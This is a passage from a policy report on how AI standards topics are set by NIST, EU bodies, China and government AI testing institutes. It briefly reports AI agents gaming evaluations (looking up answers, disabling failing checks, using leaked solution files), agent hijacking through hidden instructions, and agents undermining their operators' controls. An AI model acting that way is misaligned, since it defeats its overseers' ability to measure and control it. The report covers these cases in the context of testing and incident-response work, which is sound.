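| Technical measures against the risks of synthetic content | A classification of techniques such as watermarking, or ways to measure how well they work | Not chosen for the pilot |

All four topics fall under headings that NIST had already placed in its top tier, so stakeholders were choosing among subjects that NIST considered at least partly ready. The project is also restricted to topics with "a science-backed body of work". The process combines the measurement view with the stakeholder view, since the state of the research limits the list and stakeholders help to pick from it. NIST made the final choice, and says it relied on stakeholder input and adjusted the topics to reduce overlap with standards that committees were already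 writing.

The TEVV draft probably has a modest scope because of the concern about overlap. SC 42 already has a series on AI testing, and NIST does not plan to cover particular test methods. NIST (2025) described the document as an overarching framework that would help practitioners design tests for a specific system and fit alongside the ISO/IEC series. A company would use it to decide what it needs to learn about a system, and would look elsewhere for the test itself.

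### What the documentation draft contains

The documentation draft has progressed furthest. It has one template for datasets and another for models, and an organisation can claim to conform if its published documentation meets the requirements in the template. The draft only recommends how to produce the documentation. Organisations can add "profiles", which extend the templates. Nothing in the draft is compulsory, and NIST explains that its use of the word "shall" has no regulatory meaning.

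The draft covers developers' possible concerns as well as what customers might want to know. These concerns include the staff time that documentation takes, its possible effect on release dates, and the protection of commercial secrets. The draft also notes that test results that help a customer judge a model may help an attacker too, so writers have to weigh being informative against being careful. A draft based only on consultation with people who read documentation might have asked for more disclosure.

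NIST narrowed the scope because existing practice was limited. The original topic could have included whole AI systems, but the draft covers only datasets and models, and it defines a model as the architecture and parameters alone. This leaves out the filters that many companies run on a chatbot's output. Chatbot users interact with the model and the filters together, so documentation of the whole system would often be more useful to them. Amironesei and Dunietz say that there is too little literature on documenting systems to base a standard on, and that they found no principled way to decide which components to include. They invite reviewers to suggest one.

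NIST plans to revise the draft and send the final version to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI puts it forward, SC 42's members will vote on whether to start a project. If they agree, the text will go through the usual stages and will probably change. NIST does not expect to maintain the document after that.

It is too early to tell whether zero drafts save time. NIST took 16 months from the start of the project to publish its first full draft. ISO/IEC 42001 went from an advisory group to a registered project in ten months, although the committee still had most of the drafting to do. A zero draft will save time only if it shortens the committee's work by more than the time NIST spent beforehand. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a talk by the head of NIST's AI research division, counted both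 the documentation and TEVV drafts as released for comment, but NIST had published only the outline for TEVV. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the documentation draft as the pilot's first document.

### The NIST AI Consortium

The consortium is a more formal way for organisations to influence NIST's work. NIST announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and it started work in January 2024. It began with about 200 members and grew to more than 280 companies, universities and non-profit organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it, widened its aims to include innovation and the adoption of AI, and invited new members. About 200 more organisations had applied by that summer, according to Schlenoff. Six task groups do the work:

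- One helps with the TEVV zero draft.
- Another develops tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, for use in NIST's ARIA programme, which studies the effects of AI systems.
- A group on evaluation methods identifies and ranks gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
- A group on the limitations of generative AI works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on problems such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning.
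- The documentation group prepares templates for datasets, models, whole systems and test results.
- A group on chemical and biological security, which NIST has restarted, shares ways to measure AI's relevance to those risks.

The group on evaluation methods influences priorities most directly, because ranking open questions is part of its job. The documentation group's scope includes the systems that NIST left out of the zero draft, so its members may supply some of the material a later standard would need.

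NIST has since added Task Group 8, which covers the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents. The group followed a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, where more than 400 participants came from government, industry, universities, standards organisations and civil society. They warned that an agent's failures might unfold faster than people could respond. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans after the workshop. NIST planned to develop voluntary principles for incidents with highly capable agents, to convene Task Group 8 so that organisations that develop and evaluate such agents could discuss incidents, and to set up a separate community to identify gaps and suggest guidance. In October NIST and two federal security agencies issued voluntary practices for cases in which an agent acts without instruction to undermine its operator's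 controls. Members of Task Group 8 gave feedback on these practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A problem that stakeholders raised at a workshop became an item on NIST's work programme within about six months.

Outsiders find it hard to judge how much influence the members have overall. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST does credit the members with helping to shape a classification of the tools that AI agents use. It sorts agents by whether they can only read information or can also change things, and by whether they work in a trusted setting. For example, a coding agent in a company's own repository and an agent that controls a computer can both make changes, but the second works in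 an untrusted environment.

The consortium's new direction followed a recommendation in President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, not a decision by its members. FedScoop described the change as part of the administration's move away from the word "safety". Members can propose and rank topics inside the consortium, but the government sets its aims.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's work on agents uses several kinds of consultation at once. CAISI, its AI testing centre, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. As ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) explains, it has three pillars:

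- support for industry-led standards and for American leadership in international committees;
- support for open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents connect to tools and to each other;
- research on the security and identity of agents.

For the first pillar, NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, then writes voluntary guidelines that industry committees can use. For the second, it asks developers what prevents different companies' agents from working together. The third includes research on ways to check which agent is acting and on whose authority, which matters when someone's agent tries to make a payment.

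The consultation on security began before the launch, in January 2026, when NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked how to measure and improve the security of agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are slowing adoption. Most commenters also thought that established cybersecurity principles still applied but needed adapting. They asked the government to provide practical guidance, help organisations share information, and promote standards, which are supporting roles consistent with wanting industry to lead.

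A paper on agent identity that NIST published in February drew more than 600 emails from sectors including finance, healthcare and cloud computing. According to Schlenoff, the main requests were for NIST to build on existing protocols, show how agents can work safely across organisational boundaries, and deal with cases in which one agent delegates a task to another. NIST will next write a report on the feedback, followed by a project description that settles the scope. The final product will be a practice guide with example designs.

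The listening sessions covered healthcare, financial services and education. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* asked each applicant for up to one page on what was preventing adoption in their organisation, and announced virtual workshops for April 2026 with limited places. In May, a CAISI official described a project to reduce barriers to using agents in the three sectors, and said that NIST's network helped identify which standards a particular sector needed. She did not name any standard that had come out of the sessions, but the workshops had been planned for only a few weeks earlier.

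Schlenoff noted in his talk that summer that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. About a dozen companies have gone ahead on their own and formed the Blueprint Alliance, which they presented in autumn 2026 at a conference held by Okta, a seller of identity and access management software. An Okta executive explained in SC Media's *Okta* that "nobody else was taking the initiative". The alliance wants to build on existing open protocols and has published six principles, such as giving every agent its own identity and limiting its access to what its task requires.

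The alliance is good evidence that companies will work on a standard they need without waiting for a government. It also shows how an alliance's members shape the content of its standards. The six principles are mostly about identity management, which is Okta's business, and SC Media found it unclear how a company that protects data could apply them. A national standards body has to let other interests comment before it approves a text, while a private alliance can choose its members.

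### The German roadmap and the British hub

Germany has consulted stakeholders on a much longer list of topics. DIN and DKE, the German organisation for electrical standards, published the first edition of their standardisation roadmap for AI in November 2020, with support from the federal economics ministry. About 300 people worked on it in seven groups. More than 570 people from industry, research, government and civil society took part in the second edition, published in December 2022. Four of its nine working groups dealt with basic concepts, safety and security, testing and certification, and the interaction of people and AI systems, which are common to all uses of AI. The other five each covered one sector: industrial automation, mobility, medicine, financial services, and energy and the environment.

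The groups surveyed existing standards in their areas and listed what was missing. The second edition contains 116 needs, compared with more than 70 in the first. DIN and DKE drew six main recommendations from this material. The first was a certification programme for trustworthy AI, and the others concerned data quality, the role of people throughout a system's life, medical systems that continue to learn after approval, safe AI in transport, and data standards for energy systems.

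The roadmap gives more people a chance to get a need listed than NIST's zero drafts do, and its sector groups make it more likely that someone will notice a problem specific to hospitals or power grids. But it does much less to get a standard written for any particular need. Each of the 116 needs still requires a committee that wants to take it on and experts who will write the text, so the list is more useful as a record of what people want than as a guide to what to work on first. A roadmap also goes out of date quickly. DIN and DKE published the second edition within days of ChatGPT's release, too soon for the working groups to consider what a general-purpose chatbot would mean for their sectors.

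Britain relies on a standing service, the AI Standards Hub, which runs workshops and online forums where participants identify priorities and try to agree on strategy. It supports these with a searchable database of AI standards, training courses, and research, including gap analyses. The Hub says it gives special consideration to groups traditionally left out of standards work, including civil society organisations and small firms. It does not write standards or vote on them, so someone has to take any need a workshop identifies to a committee such as BSI's ART/1. The Hub's training is partly meant to prepare people to do this.

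### Who can afford to take part

The main objection to letting stakeholders choose the topics is that those who take part are mostly the ones who can afford to. Committee work takes years, and a large technology company can pay several employees to do it, while a patients' group may not have one person to spare. If participants choose the topics, the priorities will lean towards what large companies want. The organisations that NIST lists as having commented on the draft of its 2024 plan include trade associations such as the Business Roundtable, BSA (software companies) and CTIA (the wireless industry), but also Control AI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI.

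Joining the consortium is harder for small groups. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, only organisations can join, and each must sign a research agreement naming everyone who will contribute, even informally. Members may describe their participation only in NIST-approved wording and must clear outside articles about it with NIST. An advocacy group that depends on speaking publicly might reasonably decline those terms. Foreign organisations are welcome to apply, and there is no deadline.

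Zero drafts are meant to make it easier to contribute to standards. Anyone can read a draft for free and email comments without joining an organization. NIST accepts marked-up copies, letters and bullet points. A nurse or researcher with an afternoon to spare could therefore influence the text before it reaches a committee. NIST's staff also do the drafting that volunteers would otherwise do.

This reply works well for the early stage but less well for the later one, because SC 42 can rewrite whatever it receives. If the nurse's suggestion gets into the zero draft and a company objects to it two years later, someone on a national committee has to defend it. NIST may do so, but it has promised to be only one participant among many. Easy access to the first draft therefore gives small organisations less influence than a seat on the committee would.

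Overly technical discussions are an obstacle as well as money. Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that works on digital rights, said at the May 2026 panel that involving a wide range of professions had historically been difficult. Discussions often became so technical that people could not see how their own work was relevant. More listening sessions would not solve this unless the organisers changed how they ran them.

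The questions organisers ask also affect which problems come up. CAISI's sector sessions asked organisations what was holding back their use of AI. A hospital could answer that it did not know how to compare products, which might well lead to a useful standard. A patient whom an AI system had misdiagnosed would have had no organisation to apply through, and the question was not about harm to patients. Supporters of the stakeholder view can reply that this is a fault of one consultation, which could be fixed by inviting patients and paying their expenses. That would still require a sponsor with money and a reason to do it, which in most countries is likely to be the government.

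## The view that governments should direct standards work

Some people think governments should decide what standards are for, rather than only paying, for example, for patients to attend consultations and leaving the choice of topics to participants. One group thinks public law should set what standards must achieve, because legislators answer to everyone an AI system might harm. The European Union's AI Act is the main example. Another group thinks governments should use standards strategically to their country's advantage, as they might use trade policy or research funding. China has taken this approach openly for years, and the United States has moved closer to it since 2025.

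### The case for starting with the law

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its most detailed requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include AI used in recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and medical devices. Companies that provide them must manage the risks, govern their data properly and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, among other duties. Legislators left the details of how to meet these requirements to be set out in standards.

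Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain why law and standards need each other. A legal duty to manage risks is only a general principle until somebody breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks that an auditor can follow. Without standards, each provider would have to invent its own way to prove compliance, and assessors would have to judge evidence in a different form from each one. In their account, the law sets the required results, standards give companies reproducible ways to show they have achieved them, and assessors check whether they have.

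A legislature can also put topics on the agenda that laboratories and companies might leave until later. For example, the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, so the EU needs a standard on human oversight. NIST put how to combine people and AI systems in its lowest tier because the basic research was missing. Supporters of the legal approach can answer that companies are selling these systems now, and that someone wrongly denied a loan by one should not have to wait for the research.

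### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The European Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. It made its first request on AI in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and replaced it on 23 June 2025. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) explains that the request had to match the final text of the Act and that the committees had reported significant delays. The topics stayed the same, and the new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision.

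The Commission consulted the European standards organisations, the EU-funded stakeholder groups and the European AI Board, and it obtained the opinion of a committee set up under the EU's standardisation law. CEN and CENELEC could have refused the request, but because they accepted, they must give the Commission a work programme and report on progress every three months.

JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. As in SC 42, national bodies supply the experts. The drafters choose their verbs carefully because "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. They also write an Annex Z, a table at the end of the standard that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. If the standard covers only part of an article, the annex must list what is missing. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the annex because a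 company's legal protection depends on it.

National bodies then comment and vote on the draft in a public enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC made an exception for AI. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would see the drafts before the enquiry. If the enquiry went well, there would be no second vote, and JTC 21 would address the comments in the next version of the standard. A national body that voted yes but asked for changes might therefore see the text take legal effect without them. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary.

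Finally, the Commission assesses whether the standard meets the request and covers the intended legal requirements. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with those requirements, so an authority that disagrees has to show why.

The first standard to complete this process for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management systems. JTC 21 was about to put it out for enquiry in October 2025, and the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. That was nearly three and a half years after the first request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, explains that the presumption covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk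 rules to December 2027 and August 2028 partly because the standards were late, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### The ten topics

The Commission took its list of topics from the Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes the expected content of standards on most of these topics.

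| Topic | Article of the Act | What the standard should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | A continuous process for finding and reducing risks to people, with tests to show that the measures work |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | Ways to judge whether datasets are representative, correct and complete, and to deal with bias |
| Record keeping | 12 | A minimum set of information to log, and a method for deciding what else to log |
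| Transparency | 13 | The information that organisations using a system need in order to understand and oversee it |
| Human oversight | 14 | How to choose oversight measures and test whether they work, with people taking part where necessary |
| Accuracy | 15 | How to choose, measure and report suitable metrics and thresholds |
| Robustness | 15 | How to make systems cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and how to test this |
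| Cybersecurity | 15 | Technical and organisational measures that suit the level of risk |
| Quality management | 17 | The provider's internal processes, including monitoring after a product is on sale |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Procedures for providers who assess themselves and for outside assessors |

The request does not cover the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The standards should still apply to a high-risk system that contains such a model, for example a recruitment tool built on a commercial language model.

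The list is not in order of priority, and all ten topics had the same deadline, so the law set the agenda but not which standard would be finished first. The first standard the Commission cited covers how a company organises itself, and that kind of standard depends least on new measurement science. Standards for robustness and accuracy depend on it more, and even the Joint Research Centre thinks a standard may not be able to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. The state of the science therefore seems to affect how soon a standard is finished, even when the law requires the topic.

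### How the Joint Research Centre judges a standard

Much of the Commission's influence lies in deciding which existing standards are good enough. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed eight documents from IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards. Two experts from the Joint Research Centre read each document separately, filled in the same questionnaire and then met to agree on an assessment. They asked:

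- whether the document dealt with AI in general or only with certain methods;
- whether it suited every high-risk use or only some sectors;
- whether it was mature and detailed enough for a provider to use;
- how difficult it would be to comply with it, and to check that somebody had;
- what it left out, and whether it filled a gap that other standards had left.

The experts also scored each document from 0 to 1 on every relevant article of the Act, roughly by multiplying the breadth of its coverage by the depth. The scores were only indicative because the experts set them by discussion.

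One of the eight, IEEE 7000, sets out a process for building ethical values into a product's design. The reviewers liked it because it leads to specific product requirements that an assessor can trace. But it lets the company choose the values, so a company could follow every step and still not address the risks to fundamental rights that the Act is about. An assessor would have to look at the chosen values as well as the process.

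The reviewers found a different problem in a draft IEEE standard on transparency. Its highest levels called for explanations of a system's decisions that might need experimental research methods, and the reviewers thought these might not be ready for a harmonised standard. They recommended the simpler, better-established levels. In its request, the Commission similarly tells standards bodies to follow the "state of the art", which it defines as consolidated findings that people in the field accept as good practice. This does not necessarily include research at an experimental stage. The definition is close to NIST's idea of readiness, although here it affects the content of a standard more than the choice of topic.

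An advisory group in JTC 21 was stricter about which documents could support the Act. It ruled out technical reports, because they contain no requirements, and drafts that might not be finished in time.

Once the Act was final, the Joint Research Centre described six characteristics that harmonised standards should have:

- They deal with risks to people's health, safety and rights.
- They cover AI products, from the first design to monitoring after sale.
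- They contain clear requirements that an assessor can verify, but not so many that companies cannot cope.
- They apply across sectors, with extra rules for particular sectors or types of system where necessary.
- They take account of current techniques, including generative AI.
- They fit together as a set and make the trade-offs between requirements explicit.

The first two count against much of SC 42's work, which the Centre says tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. Suppose a bank's lending system turns down creditworthy applicants from one district. A process built around the bank's objectives may rate the risk as small if the bank loses little money, even though the applicants have lost the chance of a loan. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess the impact of their AI systems, but it is a management standard for the organisation, and JTC 21 wrote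 EN 18286 separately for the Act. The Joint Research Centre's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that the international standards under consideration covered part of the Act's requirements, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps.

### What national bodies can still decide

Because the Commission chooses topics and JTC 21 writes the texts, a national standards body has much less say over the agenda than in ISO, where it can propose its own projects. It still decides whom to send, which leadership posts to seek and how to vote. The *AI Standards & Assurance Roadmap* (2023) from Ireland's national standards body, the NSAI, directs Irish effort towards influencing the European and international committees, through a mirror committee for both SC 42 and JTC 21, rather than proposing a separate Irish programme of AI standards.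 Votes on European standards matter a good deal because members in 34 countries adopt each standard in identical form.

Small countries also have to decide which projects to follow. ILNAS's *Technical Standardization Data Sheet Trustworthy AI* (2025) lists 23 national delegates for AI in Luxembourg. In November 2025, SC 42 had 46 projects under way and JTC 21 had 27, about three per delegate. Luxembourg's delegates cannot contribute much to all of them, so their choices in effect set national priorities, whether or not anyone writes them down.

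NSAI also announced that it would prepare to become a notified body for AI, an organisation that a government authorises to assess products under EU law. It called this strategically important for Ireland, which hosts many of the largest technology companies. Like BSI, NSAI would then earn money by checking compliance with standards it had helped to write.

### Standards as national strategy

Supporters of government direction argue that a country needs a strategy for standards work, first because standards affect trade. If an international standard matches the way a country's companies already work, they have little to change, while their competitors must redesign products or pay for new tests. Voting in ISO is by country, so governments that stay out leave the decisions to those that take part. A government can also pay for years of committee work that no single company would fund, and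 coordinate positions across many committees.

China has the most explicit one. Unlike ANSI, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is a government agency. In 2024 SAC, the industry ministry, the cyberspace regulator and the state planning commission issued guidelines for a national system of AI standards. They divide the field into seven parts, running from basic concepts, computing infrastructure and key technologies to products, industrial uses, other sectors, and safety and governance. They also set numerical targets for 2026:

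- more than 50 new national and industry standards;
- more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying the standards;
- participation in more than 20 international standards.

The targets count documents and companies, so China could meet all of them with standards that do little good. But they specify what officials and committees should produce and by when, which neither NIST's tiers nor the German roadmap does.

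Safety standards come mainly from TC260, SAC's technical committee for cybersecurity. Early in 2024 it published basic security requirements for generative AI services, with a list of 31 risks. Companies test their models on questions about these risks, and human checkers must accept at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 or more answers. A company must not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. Companies were to carry out the document's assessment when they registered a service with the authorities, which linked it directly to regulation. A revised version became a national standard in 2025 and took effect that November, along with two other standards on training data and data labelling. A mandatory standard on marking AI-generated content had taken effect in September 2025.

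Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, these requirements include a minimum score. A government can set a threshold without waiting for dozens of countries to agree, and it also chooses what the threshold measures. The 31 risks include discrimination and infringement of privacy, but the first group on the list is content that violates "core socialist values". The 90% figure reflects an administrative decision about how many bad answers to tolerate, and a more precise test would not show whether that decision was right.

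### What two American administrations asked of NIST

The United States has traditionally let industry lead standards work, and NIST still describes its approach as industry-led, market-driven and voluntary. But presidents decide what NIST works on. President Biden's order of October 2023 aimed at "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and in July the White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, with more than 90 recommended actions. NIST counts 31 that it must lead and 15 that it must support. According to a second NIST presentation, NIST (2026), the plan names the agency directly in over 25 actions, so some of NIST's assignments presumably came through its parent department, Commerce, which has a part in more than 60.

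| Subject | 2023 order | 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in general | Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities | Develop the science of measuring and evaluating AI; help federal agencies run their own evaluations |
| National security | Focus on cyber and biological risks; guidelines for red-teaming powerful models | Build and update evaluations related to national security |
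| Synthetic content | A report on ways to label and detect it | Consider turning a deepfake evaluation programme into a guideline and a benchmark for forensic tools |
| Risk management | A companion to NIST's framework for generative AI | Remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework |
| Work abroad | A plan for global engagement on standards | Promote approaches that favour innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence |
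| Subjects without a counterpart in the 2023 instructions to NIST | – | Standards for high-security AI data centres; evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points; measuring gains in productivity |

The standards topics changed much less than the stated aims did. Both administrations wanted work on testing methods, cyber and biological risks, and the detection of synthetic content, and NIST kept its three tiers. NIST also kept working on terminology. In March 2026 it was contributing to ISO/IEC projects on reliability, the security of AI systems and the risks of generative AI, and was the editor of another on how to report AI incidents.

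Some of the continuity comes from NIST fitting existing work to new instructions. The agency presents its zero drafts under the Action Plan's call to promote American approaches in international bodies, but the project began four months before the plan came out. It lists experiments on agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions take control of an AI agent, under the task of developing measurement science, but it had published the first results in January 2025. NIST's existing programme is useful to a government that wants better tests for almost any purpose.

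Topics that depend on a judgement about social harm were less secure. No new finding about the three subjects prompted the instruction to delete them from the Risk Management Framework. In March 2026, eight months after the plan, the revision was still among NIST's future tasks. None of the 15 titles in NIST's March 2026 list of its contributions to ISO/IEC projects mentions bias or fairness, but this may mean little, because in 2024 SC 42 had published a specification on treating unwanted bias.

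Changes like this are a problem for the strategic view. Writing an international standard can take four years, as long as a presidential term. Committees also cite NIST's framework in their own standards, so when the US government edits it for political reasons, committees in other countries have to decide whether to adopt the changes. The case for government direction is stronger if it is limited to subjects on which successive administrations agree, but those subjects need the least political direction.

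### Questions of rights

The legal approach has a different weakness. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, points out that the EU's system for product law was meant to keep political decisions with the EU institutions and leave standards bodies with "purely technical" ones. This works reasonably well for products such as toasters, because engineers can measure how hot the casing gets and doctors know what temperature burns skin. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes harmonised standards and the CE mark, the label on products that meet EU rules, as long-established tools for product safety. Under the AI Act, these tools must also protect fundamental rights, which the Joint Research Centre lists among the new elements that a risk management standard has to address.

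JTC 21 is writing a standard on managing bias. Any fairness test involves choosing how large a gap is acceptable, for example between the rates at which a recruitment tool shortlists men and women, so the committee's members face that choice. They are unelected experts sent by national standards bodies, often from companies that sell such tools.

Defenders of the EU's arrangement point out that the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights and data protection, and that it wants public authorities to participate at every stage. Standards may not contradict the Act's definitions, and the Commission can refuse to cite one that falls short. These checks are worth having and would probably catch a standard that left out part of an article. They are less useful on questions the legislators left open. For example, the Act doesn't specify an acceptable difference in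 shortlisting rates, so the Commission has no figure to check a standard against.

A standard can instead require a procedure under which the provider must choose a fairness measure, justify it in view of the risks and keep the evidence. The Joint Research Centre takes a similar approach to accuracy thresholds, which it thinks standards may be unable to set for every system. Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards for methods and documentation, with separate sector standards for thresholds, since a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Both approaches pass some hard decisions from JTC 21 to the provider or to another committee.

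JTC 21 seems to have been cautious about rights and ethics. ILNAS lists the committee's document on assessing the impact on fundamental rights as a technical report, and its guidelines on ethical issues as a technical specification. The Joint Research Centre says that documents containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. The document that deals most directly with rights will therefore probably have little legal force. That is sensible if one thinks committees should not settle such matters, but it leaves providers without a standard to follow.

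The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests two ways to fill the gap. The Commission could use its power to write "common specifications" on safety and rights where harmonised standards do not address them, or a public benchmarking institute could take up the questions that JTC 21 avoids. Either would put the decision closer to people who are accountable for it. But the Commission would need technical staff to write good specifications, and its lack of them is one reason it relies on standards bodies.

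Openness would also help, since people cannot object to a value judgement they cannot see. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which people had usually had to buy. That ruling helps once a standard is finished, but in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to ensure that AI standards are also drafted more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

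### Splitting international standards

If governments in every large market direct their own standards, a company may have to do the same work several times. A firm that sells a medical chatbot in Europe and China could get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its customers, follow EN 18286 for the AI Act and test the chatbot's answers against TC260's list of risks. Large companies can afford this, but the cost might keep a small one from selling abroad.

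The European reply is that the EU uses international standards where it can. Cooperation agreements between CEN and ISO, and between CENELEC and the IEC, allow European bodies to adopt an international text instead of writing their own. For the AI Act, however, the Commission set the condition that a harmonised standard should build on an ISO or IEC text only if that text is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, and with EU values. Bisconti and Galisai recommend reusing international clauses wherever possible and writing new ones only where European law imposes a duty that has no counterpart elsewhere. That would limit duplication, though the Joint Research Centre's findings suggest that much new text is still needed.

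China and the United States do not say they want separate systems either. China's target of helping to develop more than 20 international standards only makes sense if it expects those standards to matter, and NIST sends experts to the same committees. The two countries compete largely inside SC 42, where each can outvote or persuade the other. This is better for users of standards than two committees that ignore each other. The rivalry may still slow the work down, because a delegation told to counter a rival has less freedom to compromise than experts who are supposed to act independently.

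Countries with different laws can agree on what to call the parts of an AI system and how to count its errors, while each decides how many errors to allow. International committees could therefore concentrate on terminology and test methods, and leave thresholds to national or European law. Some disputes would remain, because the choice of what to test is partly political. American evaluations have tested Chinese models for censorship, for example, and Chinese tests check for socialist values. Cyber and biological risks are more promising subjects for agreement, and NIST's testing centre already lists the British government's testers among its partners.

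## The view that government testing of advanced AI should lead and standards should follow

Some researchers think the government teams that test advanced AI models should lead the work on standards. They argue that these teams see new risks before anyone else in government, so their methods should become guidelines first, and then standards once enough people have tried them.

### What testers see first

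The American team, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A laboratory without such an agreement must wait until the model is released, and a standards committee usually starts work even later. Government testers can also ask intelligence and defence agencies which threats are realistic.

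Testers also find out when a test has stopped working. Some AI agents score well without solving the task, by looking up the answers online, switching off a check they are failing, or finding a solution file left in the test environment. A committee familiar only with older systems, which just answered questions, would have had no reason to guard against this. Government bodies from nine countries and the EU describe this behavior in *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide refers readers to an article about the problem by CAISI, the American team's later name.

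Metrologists would rather study a test for longer before recommending it. Testers seldom can, because a developer may release its model before the method is settled. The testers' methods are therefore already in use and have known faults, and a standards committee may do better to start from them than to write a method from scratch.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the American, British and Japanese institutes. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no power to regulate. Testing was their central activity, and they also did research, worked on standards and cooperated with other organisations. Their lack of regulatory power helps to explain the interest in standards. An institute can tell a company about a weakness it finds in that company's model, but it can influence companies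 it never tests only by publishing advice that they choose to follow. The paper also reports criticisms that the institutes specialise too narrowly and may duplicate the work of existing bodies.

Fort (2024) made the case for a larger role in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety*. She argued that the institutes were well placed to contribute because they have technical staff, belong to government, have a mandate to work with other countries and can bring together the AI organisations in their own. She proposed three models for their involvement:

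- The signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a statement on AI that ten countries and the EU signed in May 2024, work together.
- The United States and other signatories work with China.
- All countries can take part.

Fort thinks governments could pursue all three approaches at once, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. Each has a drawback. The signatories agree on a good deal, but ISO votes by country, so they would need support from outside the group. Working with China would bring in the other country with the most advanced models, but governments are reluctant to show a rival how they test for cyber or biological capabilities. A global process would make the standard more widely acceptable, but most countries have no testing team to send.

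Researchers at Oxford have argued that standards bodies are better suited to higher-level norms than to detailed specifications. Model testing shows why this might be right. A committee writing detailed rules for testing language models in 2023 would have left out reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, because models with that setting only appeared in late 2024. Scores now depend on it, and ISO can leave a standard unreviewed for up to five years. An ISO standard could instead require testers to define what they are measuring, record their settings and report their uncertainty. A testing centre could publish advice on the settings themselves and revise it as models change.

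The need for secrecy is another reason for this division of labour. A test of whether a model could help with a biological attack is useful only while its questions stay out of training data, and publishing them might help an attacker. An open standard can therefore describe how to build and run such a test, but it cannot include the questions.

### CAISSI's place inside NIST

The American centre is a good test of this view because it is part of the same agency as many of the people who work on standards. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the agency gives the centre six tasks:

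- help other parts of NIST write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber, biological and chemical ones;
- assess American and rival systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
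- look for security weaknesses, hidden malicious behaviour and foreign influence in rival countries' systems;
- work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, among others, on methods and tests;
- represent American interests abroad, by opposing foreign regulation that the US considers burdensome and by working for "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

The centre has had the task of helping industry with standards since June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, assigned it.

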